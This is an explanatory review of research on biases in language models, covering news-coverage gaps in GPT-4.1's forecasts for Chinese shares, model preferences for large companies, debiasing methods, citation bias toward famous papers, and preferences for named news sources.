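The researchers suspected that GPT-4.1 had read too little Chinese news. They could not inspect its training data, so they counted articles in two news databases, one American and one Chinese. From June 2022 to June 2024, the average company appeared in 27 Chinese articles and fewer than two American ones. For each company, they measured how far the negative coverage was concentrated in China:

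negative-news gap = (C − U) / (C + U)

C is the number of negative articles in Chinese outlets and U the number in American outlets. Nine Chinese articles and one American article give a gap of 0.8. The gap is +1 if only Chinese outlets carried negative news and −1 if only American outlets did. The researchers set the gap to 0 for companies with no negative articles in either. They calculated a positive-news gap in the same way.

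The table shows how much higher GPT-4.1's price forecast was than DeepSeek's, in yuan, according to the paper's statistical estimates.

| Kind of news | Gap of 0 | Gap of +1 (Chinese outlets only) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Positive | +4.4 | −0.7 |

GPT-4.1 was more optimistic than DeepSeek when American outlets had missed the bad news, and slightly more pessimistic when they had missed the good news. A model will probably overrate a company if its training data cover the company's new factory but not its debts, and underrate it if they cover only the debts. Chinese outlets published more negative than positive articles about the average company, while American coverage was close to balanced. The missing news was therefore mostly bad, which would explain why GPT-4.1 was too optimistic overall. Cao and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the direction of such a bias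 without knowing what is missing from the training data.

The evidence for a full reversal is weaker than the paper suggests. The −0.7 yuan is small, and the paper does not report whether it differs reliably from zero. When the good news was only in Chinese outlets, missing it reduced GPT-4.1's optimism about earnings but did not reverse it. The paper calls GPT-4.1 relatively pessimistic about these companies' earnings, but its estimates put GPT-4.1's forecasts 0.30 yuan above DeepSeek's.

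Company size could also explain part of the pattern, because American outlets mostly cover the larger Chinese companies. The analysis adjusts for size, but the adjustment moves both models' forecasts by the same amount, so it cannot rule out that GPT-4.1 is more optimistic than DeepSeek about small companies.

Some Chinese companies also list their shares on an American exchange, which requires them to publish information in English and brings them more American coverage. The difference between the models was about 30% smaller for these companies' prices and 55% smaller for their earnings. This fits the explanation, although companies that list abroad are unusual in other ways too.

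### Adding Chinese news to the prompt

In the most direct test, the researchers gave the models summaries of all the available Chinese articles about each company from the same two years, then asked for the forecasts again. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were now 0.80 yuan lower than DeepSeek's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and its earnings forecasts were only 0.02 yuan higher.

The experiment changed only the prompt and kept the companies the same, so differences between well-covered and poorly covered companies cannot explain this result. Zhang, who criticizes other parts of the paper, finds the experiment convincing.

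Almost all of the change came from GPT-4.1, which lowered its average price forecast by 3.2 yuan. DeepSeek's average moved by only 0.002 yuan. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek already had the information in the news. But even then, its forecasts might be expected to change a little with two years of added coverage, so DeepSeek may instead have made little use of the text.

The results for the business descriptions are less reliable because two of the paper's tables disagree. One lists the remaining difference in tone as 0.01, while the other implies that GPT-4.1's descriptions had become much more negative than DeepSeek's (a difference of 0.28).

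Letting the models search the web reduced the price difference by 78%, to 0.53 yuan, but did not remove it. The researchers suggest that search results are less relevant than a prepared set of articles. Both models were released after December 2024, so they might also have found the actual price while searching, which would itself narrow the difference.

### Invented companies and American companies

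Post-training might also explain the difference. If OpenAI had inadvertently trained GPT-4.1 to be optimistic about anything Chinese, a Chinese name alone should raise its forecasts. The researchers ran a placebo test on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and no news coverage. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were 0.23 yuan lower than DeepSeek's, not a significant difference. The estimate was precise enough that a difference as large as the original 2.42 yuan would have been obvious.

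Zhang asks why the models can produce forecasts for companies that do not exist, and whether their forecasts for real companies depend on company-specific information. The experiment with added news partly answers the second question, since GPT-4.1's forecasts changed when it received news about the companies. A model with no information about a company may forecast a typical share price. If GPT-4.1 did this for poorly covered companies while DeepSeek adjusted its forecasts for bad news in its training data, the models would differ on real companies and agree on invented ones.

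Zhang also asks how invented companies can have financial data. The analysis adjusts for their assets, profits and past returns, but the paper does not explain where those figures came from.

The researchers next asked both models about 5,844 American companies. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were on average 0.15 lower than DeepSeek's, again not a significant difference, so GPT-4.1 is not more optimistic than DeepSeek about companies in general. Both models were probably trained on plenty of English-language news about these companies. The paper also mentions press reports of allegations that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Such training could make the two models agree about American companies.

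The original difference survived several other changes:

- With prompts in Mandarin, it fell by about a third, to 1.52 yuan.
- With GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, in place of GPT-4.1, it was 1.66 yuan.
- With forecasts for 12 months ahead instead of six, it was 1.85 yuan.

These tests make it unlikely that the result is simply an effect of wording or language, but OpenAI might still have trained its models to respond favourably about Chinese companies they can identify. Zhang instead suggests that ChatGPT has had less exposure to Chinese users than DeepSeek, and so less chance to learn from their corrections, but the paper does not test this directly.

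Zhang also recommends repeating the study at other dates and with other American and Chinese models. Using only one date particularly weakens the accuracy result, because GPT-4.1's higher forecasts might have been more accurate if Chinese shares had risen more by the end of 2024.

### Was the news missing or under-weighted?

Cao and colleagues argue that the Chinese news was missing from GPT-4.1's training data, not just under-weighted. If the model had learned the news but given it too little weight, they reason, its old view of each company would have reduced the effect of the added articles, and the difference would have shrunk but not disappeared. Since it did disappear, they infer that the model had no such view.

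This inference is less secure than the experimental result it rests on. A model may have learned a fact but not use it until the prompt mentions it, as seems to have happened with some guidelines in the neuroradiology study. The news summaries could similarly have led GPT-4.1 to use information about events already covered in its training data. The instructions also changed, with the new prompt telling the models to evaluate each company "based on the information above", which could lead a model to disregard what it learned in training.

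A better test would be to ask GPT-4.1 about past events at these companies without supplying any articles, which would measure its knowledge of each one. If it could describe a company's fraud investigation but its forecast did not reflect it, the forecast gave the news too little weight. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) ran a similar test of models' financial knowledge with more than 197,000 questions, and found gaps that varied with the year and the company's characteristics.

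An investor can use the result without settling this question, because supplying local news removed the difference either way. The question may matter more to the developer, who would need to add Chinese news if it was missing but might need a different kind of training if the model already had it.

The same bias may also have affected human analysts. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, analysts at American brokerages became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies' earnings than analysts in China, by 0.4% of the share price. The change followed the same news gaps as GPT-4.1's forecasts and did not appear for American companies. But Cao and colleagues did not know which analysts used ChatGPT, and other events at the time may have affected the two groups differently, so they call this evidence only suggestive.

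### Equal arguments for buying and selling

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does when the arguments for buying and selling a company's shares cancel out. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for the previous five years. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented reasons to buy and to sell each company's shares. Every reason to buy came with a predicted 5% rise in the price, and every reason to sell with a predicted 5% fall.

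Six models received equal numbers of reasons to buy and reasons to sell a stock, in random order, and had to choose between buying and selling. For Diamondback Energy, for example, the reasons to buy included a cheaper way of handling waste water, and the reasons to sell included disappointing new wells. One model chose to buy and explained that the positive factors outweighed the negative ones, although the stated effects were equal.

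The researchers repeated each question ten times, in three separate rounds, and calculated a score:

score = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

A score of 0 means the model chose each option equally often, and 0.5 means it chose to buy 75% of the time. The table compares technology companies with makers of everyday goods such as food, and the largest quarter of companies with the smallest quarter.

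| Model | Technology | Everyday goods | Largest quarter | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Every model favoured the largest companies over the smallest, and all but Llama scored technology highest of the 11 sectors. The preference for size was modest. Llama decided to buy 2.5 percentage points more often for the largest quarter of companies than for the smallest, and GPT-4.1 12.5 points more often. The difference between the two models was much larger. For the largest companies, GPT-4.1 decided to buy about 55% of the time and Llama about 95%. All the companies were in the S&P 500, so the study provides little evidence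 about companies that are small by ordinary standards.

### When the evidence turns against the preference

The researchers then gave each model more arguments against its preference than for it, using the sector and size group it favoured most. Models that received only opposing arguments reversed their decisions nearly every time, but reversals were much less common when even one supporting argument remained. The models with the strongest initial preferences, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, changed their decisions least often. In one example, a model received one reason to expect a 5% rise in the shares of Halliburton, an oil services company, and two reasons to expect a 5% fall, but still chose to buy.

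In another test, on two investment styles, the researchers kept the number of arguments equal but made those against a model's preference stronger. A momentum investor buys shares that have been rising, while a contrarian buys shares that have fallen and expects them to recover. All six models preferred the contrarian arguments. Even when the opposing argument predicted a price change of 15% and the favoured one only 5%, most models reversed their decision less than 60% of the time.

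It can be rational to keep a well-founded preference when the contrary evidence is weak. But this prompt stated the size of each expected effect, and the opposing total was larger, so a model that treated those figures as correct should have changed its decision. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models may detect the imbalance and add up the figures, so the results may not apply to them.

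Gemini also wrote different arguments for each company, so it may have given more convincing reasons to buy stock in a famous company than in an obscure one, even though both arguments predicted a 5% rise. Swapping the names of famous and obscure companies in the arguments would have made the test stronger.

### Choosing between two companies

In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked four Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to compare about 150 American companies, two at a time. They asked questions such as "which is the better company to invest in?" and gave the models no arguments. They asked about each pair in both orders, three times each, and measured confidence by the probability that the model gave to its chosen ticker symbol.

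The models were more confident in companies with a higher market value, more shares and more free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments. Profitability and growth had weaker or less consistent links to confidence. On questions about financial fundamentals, the correlation between confidence and free cash flow was between 0.50 and 0.57 for the four models. On questions about risk, two of the models were more confident in companies with a lower beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, but these correlations were weaker, at −0.25 and −0.31.

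Free cash flow is an amount of money, so large companies usually have more of it. The correlation with free cash flow therefore cannot show whether the models favoured companies for their financial health or just for their size. Dimino and colleagues suggest that large and visible companies are over-represented in the training data, but they describe their correlations as "descriptive rather than causal".

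### An error or a view of risk?

A cautious investor has good reasons to prefer large companies. They are less likely to fail, and their shares are usually easier to sell. A fund that tracks the whole market also puts most of its money into them, because it holds each company in proportion to its market value. An adviser who knew nothing else about a client could reasonably suggest something similar.

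But a good company is not always a good investment. If everyone knows a company is strong, its share price probably reflects that already. A model that doesn't distinguish between the two will recommend well-known companies regardless of their share price. The preference is also harder to defend in Lee's test, where the model was told what effect to expect from each argument and was not asked about risk.

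*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Lee's study with several of the same researchers, argues that the right stance depends on the investor's mandate, the goals and limits that a client sets. By that standard, a model makes an error if it steers a client towards large companies when the client has asked for small ones. None of these studies tested for this error.

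Researchers could also judge a model's preference by checking whether the companies it favoured later earned higher returns than the others, after adjusting for risk. Lee's team and Dimino's both found a consistent preference, but neither made this check, so their results don't establish whether the preference costs investors money.

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how private investors of different ages and attitudes to risk should invest $10,000. Compared with a low-cost fund that tracks shares worldwide, the recommended portfolios were more concentrated in American shares and single sectors, followed recent trends more closely and cost more to own. The fund already gives most weight to large companies, so a reasonable preference for size does not explain the portfolios' extra risks. Changing the prompt only partly solved the problem,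 though the models tested are now old.

A shared preference for large companies could also affect markets. *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of the professional body CFA Institute, warns that models may steer many investors towards the same well-known shares. It gives the example of a small industrial company with improving profits that few analysts follow. A model may describe the company cautiously because little has been written about it, and investors may miss an opportunity.

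### How far the studies implicate training data

Lee and colleagues attribute the preferences to popularity, because large companies and well-known sectors probably appear more often in training text. But they did not measure how often each company appeared, and large companies differ from small ones in other ways. For example, companies are often large because their shares have risen for years, so a model may prefer them because its training text describes their success, rather than because it mentions them often.

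Cao's results suggest that less text about a company does not always lower a model's opinion of it. GPT-4.1 was usually too optimistic about Chinese companies that American outlets ignored, and the direction of its error depended on whether the missing news was good or bad. A preference for large companies might therefore come from the tone of what people write about them rather than the amount. Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of a model on equal amounts of text about large and small companies and varying how favourable that text is.

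No study here changed a model's training data, so the evidence is less direct than that from the experiment that trained Llama on Chinese state media. The evidence that training data are the cause is strongest for the Chinese forecasts, because Cao and colleagues showed that giving both models the same information removed the difference. They are cautious, calling the evidence "most consistent" with an information gap and accepting that post-training may contribute. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites an earlier version of the study but states less cautiously that the optimism is due to differences in training data. Training data are also a plausible explanation for the preference for large companies, but nobody has tested it.

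### Adjusting a model's stance

Park and colleagues found a way to change a model's general tendency to buy or sell without retraining it. In each of five open models, they searched for a single neuron, one of the network's many small units, that affected the decision, and added a fixed amount to its activity while the model ran. In four of the models, this could move the score in Lee's balanced test almost all the way from always selling to always buying. Adjusting Qwen3-8B to a score of 0 in this way changed 29.6% of its decisions.

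A score of 0 means only that the model chooses to buy and sell equally often across all companies. It could still favour large companies over small ones, because the adjustment targets only the overall tendency.

### Training on better forecasts

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did retrain a model, to correct a different bias. Models tend to extrapolate, treating recent changes as more lasting than they are. The researchers used Qwen3-32B and first tested it on artificial series of numbers, for which the best possible forecast is known:

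xₜ = ρ · xₜ₋₁ + noise

Each number is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a random amount. If ρ is 0, the latest number doesn't help predict the next one, so the best forecast is always the long-run average, which is zero. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is the latest number.

The researchers gave the model 40 past numbers and asked it to forecast the next two. They then gave it one more number and asked it to forecast again, to measure whether it revised its earlier forecast too much. With ρ at 0, for each unit the model raised its forecast, the actual result fell short of the new forecast by 0.456 on average. Telling the model to be a "sophisticated rational investor" did not help, and explicitly warning it about extrapolation only partly reduced the problem.

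The researchers then trained the model on about 30,000 examples paired with the best possible forecasts. They left its original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, usually less than 1% of the total. On new series, the shortfall dropped from 0.456 to 0.073 and was no longer statistically significant. The results were similar for all six values of ρ they tested.

The researchers repeated the exercise with real shares in the S&P 500. The model received a company's returns for the past 12 months, without its name or the dates, and forecast the next month's return. Nobody knows the best possible forecast for a real share, so they trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The table shows how much the forecast for next month changed when last month's return was one percentage point higher, and how much the actual return changed.

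| Measure | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original model's forecast | +0.394 |
| Retrained model's forecast | −0.120 |
| Actual return | −0.048 |

The original model predicted that rising shares would keep rising, but they tended to fall back slightly. The retrained model correctly predicted a reversal but overestimated its size. Retraining changed the relationship between forecasts and actual returns from weakly negative to weakly positive, but the new forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

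The retraining also made the forecasts too high on average. The original model's average forecast had matched the actual average return of 1.1% a month, but the retrained model's was 2.9%. The new forecasts might help an investor rank shares, but they would mislead one deciding how much to invest in shares overall.

The original model's behaviour on real shares also seems to contradict Lee's finding that models prefer contrarian arguments. Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, had the strongest contrarian preference of the six models Lee tested. But Lee's models read written arguments, while Gao's model saw only past returns. A model may favour contrarian arguments and still forecast that trends will continue, so its results on one task are a poor guide to the other.

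Gao and colleagues attribute the extrapolation partly to financial journalism and investment forums in the training data, but successful retraining does not show where a bias came from. They also did not try to correct a preference for large companies or a bias towards a country, because they had removed the company names. Developers could use the same method on forecasts for named Chinese companies, with later prices as the target. To retrain a model's advice about which companies to buy, they would first have to decide how much risk the investor should take.

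## Scientific citations: famous papers, and a taste that models share

Scientists tend to cite papers that other scientists have already cited. This is an example of the Matthew effect, described by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1968, in which well-known work gains more recognition partly because it is well known. Language models could strengthen the effect. Every citation puts a paper's title into one more document, so a training corpus probably contains a famous paper's title thousands of times and an obscure paper's title only a few times. If models suggest mostly famous papers, the researchers who use them will cite those papers even more.

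### References from memory

Algaba, Holst and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025). They sampled 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. For each one, they gave the model the title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper had. The papers had 274,951 references in total. GPT-4o had no search tool, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

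The researchers looked up every suggestion in SciSciNet, a database of scientific papers, and found a match for only about 43%. The share that exist is probably a little higher, because a manual check found that five of 58 rejected suggestions were real. About 90% of the matched suggestions were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%. Works from the top 1% appeared less than half as often in the papers' actual reference lists.

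Only 8.8% of GPT-4o's real suggestions appeared in the paper's own reference list, so the model was not simply reproducing that list. Its suggestions were also on topic, with titles about as close in meaning to the paper as the titles of the paper's actual references. But 28.7% of the real suggestions came up for more than one paper.

The task itself may explain part of the preference. A person who has read only an abstract might also suggest well-known background works and miss the obscure paper whose method the authors used.

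### Remembering only the famous titles

These percentages leave out the 57% of suggestions that matched nothing, and this omission alone could create a bias toward famous papers. Suppose a model tries to name ten famous papers and ten obscure ones, and gets eight of the famous titles right but two of the obscure ones. Famous papers then make up 80% of its matched suggestions, although they were half of its attempts.

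Models' memory does seem to work this way. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 by hand. The model got 15 completely right, made mistakes in 68 and invented 17. Among the papers that existed, the model gave more accurate details for those with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Above about 1,200 citations, it reproduced the references almost word for word. The sample is small and covers only one field.

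Algaba and colleagues controlled for the worst case, in which only the most famous of GPT-4o's suggestions exist. For example, if 12 of its 30 suggestions for a paper existed, they compared those 12 with the 12 most cited of the paper's 30 real references. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations, so faulty recall alone is unlikely to explain its preference for highly cited papers.

The difference was statistically significant in 14 of 19 fields, all except history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine. Medicine is one of the largest fields in the sample, so a shortage of papers is unlikely to explain its result. The control is very strict, so GPT-4o may still prefer famous medical papers despite failing it, but the failure means that faulty recall could account for the medical result.

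### Filling in missing citations

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) reports the same preference in other models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5), tested on papers from machine-learning conferences. The preference remained after the researchers adjusted for the suggested papers' year, title length, number of authors and venue.

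Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested six models, including GPT-5.1, on 1,746 papers about language technology published after the models' training data ended. They removed each sentence that contained citations, showed a model the sentences on either side and asked it to fill the gap with the same number of references. The papers the models chose had been cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those the authors had chosen for the same kind of citation. The gap was largest for citations that supported the paper's argument. It was much smaller for citations that expressed disagreement with earlier work or set the paper apart from it, and in those cases two models chose less cited papers than the authors had.

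These results are further evidence against faulty recall as the whole explanation. If faulty recall created the preference, the models with the most unmatched references should appear to have the strongest preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the fewest, with 82% of its references matched, yet its ratio was the highest, at 4.45. Gemini 2.0 Flash had only 48% matched and a ratio of 3.58. However, the models could not suggest papers newer than their training data, and new papers have had little time to gather citations, which would raise the ratio for every model.

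Researchers' citation choices are not a neutral standard either. Among citations that Liu and colleagues could place in a network of co-authors, 7% to 10% of those chosen by people went to the citing paper's authors or their direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of those chosen by models. A model may therefore help researchers find relevant work outside their circle, even if much of it is already famous.

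### A choice among thirty papers

When a model works from memory, its preferences are hard to separate from gaps in its knowledge. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, avoided this problem by showing models every paper they could cite. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small neural network learns to imitate a larger one. Each had 50 to 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic.

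The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented surnames and randomly assigned years. The researchers hid citation counts and venues, so a preference for particular journals or publishers could not affect the choice.

Each of 120 prompts listed 30 randomly drawn papers and called for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. The limit was essential because, in a trial without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic completed the task. They rarely cited anything outside the list, and the researchers removed such references before the analysis.

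### Comparison with indifferent choice

Someone choosing papers at random would still cite some more than others. To find out how much more, the researchers simulated random choices. For each prompt, they randomly drew as many papers as the model had cited from the same 30, and repeated this 150 times.

An average paper appeared in 30 prompts and received about ten random citations. The most-cited tenth, 12 papers, received about 16 each, or 15.6% of the total. The table compares this share with the results for seven of the eleven models.

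| Chooser | Citations going to the top tenth of papers (%) | Papers never cited (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 2 |
| Indifferent choice | 15.6 | 0 |

Twelve papers that each appeared 30 times and were cited every time would receive about 30% of all citations. The models with the strongest preferences therefore cited their favourites nearly every time they saw them. Every model also had at least two papers that it never cited. If a model picked ten of the 30 papers at random each time, the probability of it passing over a given paper 30 times in a row would be (2/3)³⁰, or about five in a million.

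The gap between a model's choices and random ones measures the strength of its preference but not its error, because a careful reviewer would not choose at random either. Every prompt had the same topic, knowledge distillation or model compression, but some of the 120 papers are mainly about other things, such as agile flight or the video game Minecraft. A reviewer with room for only ten papers could reasonably leave those out every time.

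### One preference across three companies

The researchers then checked whether the models favoured the same papers. For each model and each paper, they calculated

preference = c/n − r

where n is the number of times the model saw the paper, c is the number of times it cited it, and r is the citation rate under indifferent choice. A paper that a model cited in 27 of 30 prompts has a preference of about 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57.

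The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, or 0.71 after adjusting for random noise. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). When a paper appeared in a prompt, all eleven models cited it in 2.5% of cases, and none of them cited it in 19%. If the models had chosen independently, all eleven would have cited it in about five cases in a million, and none in about 1% of cases.

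The models tended to favour papers about core distillation methods over papers that apply distillation to a particular problem. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was one favourite, while a paper on 3D object detection was among the least popular. A score based on keywords for methods and applications correlated at 0.54 with the models' average preference. The researchers chose the keywords after the main experiment, so the score only roughly describes what the models prefer.

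### Rewording and swapping the abstracts

The models' training data probably included many of these papers, so the models might have recognised the wording and recalled how often people cite them. To test this, the researchers had each of the eleven models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts. GPT-5 mini then repeated the task with each rewritten set, using the same panels of 30.

Four of the sets kept the content but shared almost no five-word sequences with the originals. GPT-5 mini's preferences for these versions correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00. The lowest correlations, about 0.92, came from two sets that also changed the meaning. GPT-5 mini was therefore responding to content, not exact phrases. It could still have recognised a paper from its main idea.

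In another test, a form of label swap, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record but left the invented surname, the year and the position in the list unchanged. About 97% of the preference moved with the text. The remaining influences were small. The invented surnames and years explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. Most of that came from the surnames, and this influence is plainly an error because the researchers had assigned the surnames at random.

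### Why mixing models removes so little

A journal or university worried about this concentration might encourage people to use different models, but this would have limited effect because these models mostly favour the same papers.

Alemohammad and colleagues measured the effect by counting the papers that two reviews had in common. If reviewers had no preference among papers, two reviews would share about 0.83 papers on average. Two reviews by the same model shared about 0.50 more. When all eleven models wrote equal numbers of reviews, this excess fell by only 28%, to 0.36.

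A simplified version of the researchers' formula explains why:

excess = S + I/L

S is the part of the preference that all the models share, I is the part specific to each model, and L is the number of models. The formula assumes that the model-specific parts are equally strong and unrelated. Adding models shrinks only the second term. The measured values imply that S is about 0.34 and I about 0.15, so roughly 69% of the excess would remain no matter how many similar models were added.

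Unequal shares worked better. The best mixture left about 55% of the excess on prompts the researchers had not used to choose the shares. But it used only the three models with the weakest preferences, and the best single model left about 60%. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding models with strong preferences, not from variety. A possible drawback is that the models closest to indifferent choice were generally the oldest and smallest, and they may spread their citations more evenly because they are worse at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

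### The comparison with experts

If the models were picking the most relevant papers, experts should favour the same ones. To test this, eight researchers who knew the field did 53 of the 120 tasks, with the same papers and the same limit. They gave 18.9% of their citations to the top tenth of papers, almost exactly the 18.7% expected if they had chosen at random. The random figure is higher than before because luck matters more with fewer tasks. On the same tasks, the models gave the top tenth between 24.5% and 31.9% of their citations. The experts' choices also overlapped with the leading models' choices no more than expected by chance.

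The experts had only selected papers, while the models had also written a text. The researchers therefore ran the models again and asked only for a list. The top tenth still received between 22.9% and 34.5%, so the difference in the task does not explain the gap.

The main weakness is that one person did 41 of the 53 tasks, so the pooled result mostly reflects that person's choices and is weak evidence of whether experts in general share a preference. The other seven people did 12 tasks between them, in which an average paper appeared only three times. Their choices were also close to chance, but only a very strong preference would have shown up in so few tasks.

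The main expert's results are also puzzling, because the expert saw the same mixture of central and marginal papers as the models but showed no stable preference for any of them. The expert may have aimed for variety, chosen papers to fit a different argument each time, or worked quickly. The reason is unknown because the researchers did not ask for written explanations. Since the expert's choices look random, they are a poor standard for what a good review should cite.

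Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that their study could have missed a preference among the experts up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's. They call this a sensitivity bound, not a formal confidence limit. The result is good evidence that the main expert's preferences were much weaker than the models'. A stronger study would have many specialists each complete the full set of tasks, to show whether individual experts have stable preferences and whether they agree.

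### Absorbed consensus or common judgement

The researchers leave open two explanations for the shared preference. The models may have absorbed a citation consensus from their training corpora, by learning either which of these papers people cite or what kind of paper people cite. Or they may have separately arrived at a similar judgement of what makes a paper worth citing. The paraphrase and swap tests are consistent with both explanations, because a model needs an abstract's content both to recognise a paper and to judge it.

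In a further experiment, the researchers added the models' own texts to the pool and had eight of the models choose again over 11 more rounds. By the last round, real papers made up less than a tenth of the pool, but the models still favoured some of the generated papers over others by more than chance. No training corpus could have contained those papers, so a model can prefer one paper to another without recognising either.

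The models agreed much less about the generated papers than about the real ones, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.68 respectively. But each model was probably judging its own generated papers, because the pool grew by 120 papers a round, which is the output of a single model. Low agreement would then be unsurprising, and it may not mean that the models share opinions only about papers they know from training. A fair test would require all the models to judge the same new papers.

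The simplest next step would be to repeat the study with papers published after every model's training data ended. If the shared preference disappeared, the models must have relied on what they knew about particular papers. If it remained, the question would still be open, because a model trained on older papers could have learned that work on core methods attracts citations.

To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to change the training text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media. They could train two copies of an open model on the same papers but alter the citations, so that one corpus mostly cites core methods and the other mostly cites applications. Both copies would then choose among new papers that specialists had rated for quality without seeing the authors' names. If each copy favoured the kind of paper its corpus cited most, the preference would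 be an absorbed consensus. If both favoured the papers the specialists rated highly, a common judgement of quality would be the better explanation. Ideally, both copies would be trained from scratch, since an existing model may already have absorbed the usual consensus.

### Finding papers with a model

Users often check a model's references by asking other models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models and could not confirm between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references. When at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. But requiring models to agree favours famous papers, which several models are likely to have learned, and would reject a real but obscure paper that only one model named. Looking up the title in a database avoids this problem.

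Confirmed references were typically well known, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations depending on the model. Naser's prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" works, so these figures partly reflect the request. Someone who wants less familiar research should at least leave out such words.

A search tool can find papers that a model does not remember, but the model may still pick the same few from the results. In the trial without a limit, models cited most of the papers they saw, so a researcher can ask for every relevant paper in the search results and then choose which to cite.

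## The same content under a different name: websites, publishers and universities

The models that favoured the same papers on knowledge distillation were not shown where those papers had appeared, but in ordinary use models are often given the source. A search result comes with a web address, a news story with the name of an outlet, and a manuscript often with the name of a university. A preference for certain names, called source preference, is easier to test than most other biases because researchers can hide a name or attach it to different text without knowing anything about the model's training data.

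### Equivalent stories from different outlets

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, proposed that models learn organisations' reputations along with facts about them, and that these reputations predictably affect which information a model selects. They tested 12 mostly small models from six developers, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

In the main test, a model received two news stories with the same meaning, each under a different outlet's name, and had to choose which had higher journalistic standards. Other versions used research papers under the names of journals and conferences, and products under the names of online shops. The researchers varied the pairings and the order, so a model with no source preference would choose each name about half the time.

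The larger models had clear preferences, and those with strong preferences ranked the sources in a similar order. When the researchers asked the models directly which source was better, the answers did not always match the models' choices, so asking a chatbot which newspapers are trustworthy is a poor way to predict which ones it will use.

The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. A careful person would also take the subject into account, since a journal's name is most informative about papers in its own field.

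Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Models also weighed an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or its age in years.

### News outlets in a model's citations

Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

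Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in the citations that models add to their answers. They gave five models 1,340 questions about the news, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event. They measured the tilt as

citation preference index = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100

where L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. A score of 10 means that 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning articles. The models scored between 5.0 and 10.6, so the tilt was modest. Removing the outlets' names left only a slight tilt, and swapping them almost reversed it. Six ordinary retrieval programs, which rank pages by how well they match a question, scored between −2.8 and 1.6 on the same articles.

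The researchers conclude that models recognise an outlet's politics from its name but struggle to recognise an article's politics from its text. GPT-4o identified the leaning correctly 99.8% of the time from the name alone and 63.6% of the time from the text alone. The test may account for part of this gap, because the correct answers came from ratings of whole outlets, and a left-leaning outlet can publish an article with no obvious leaning.

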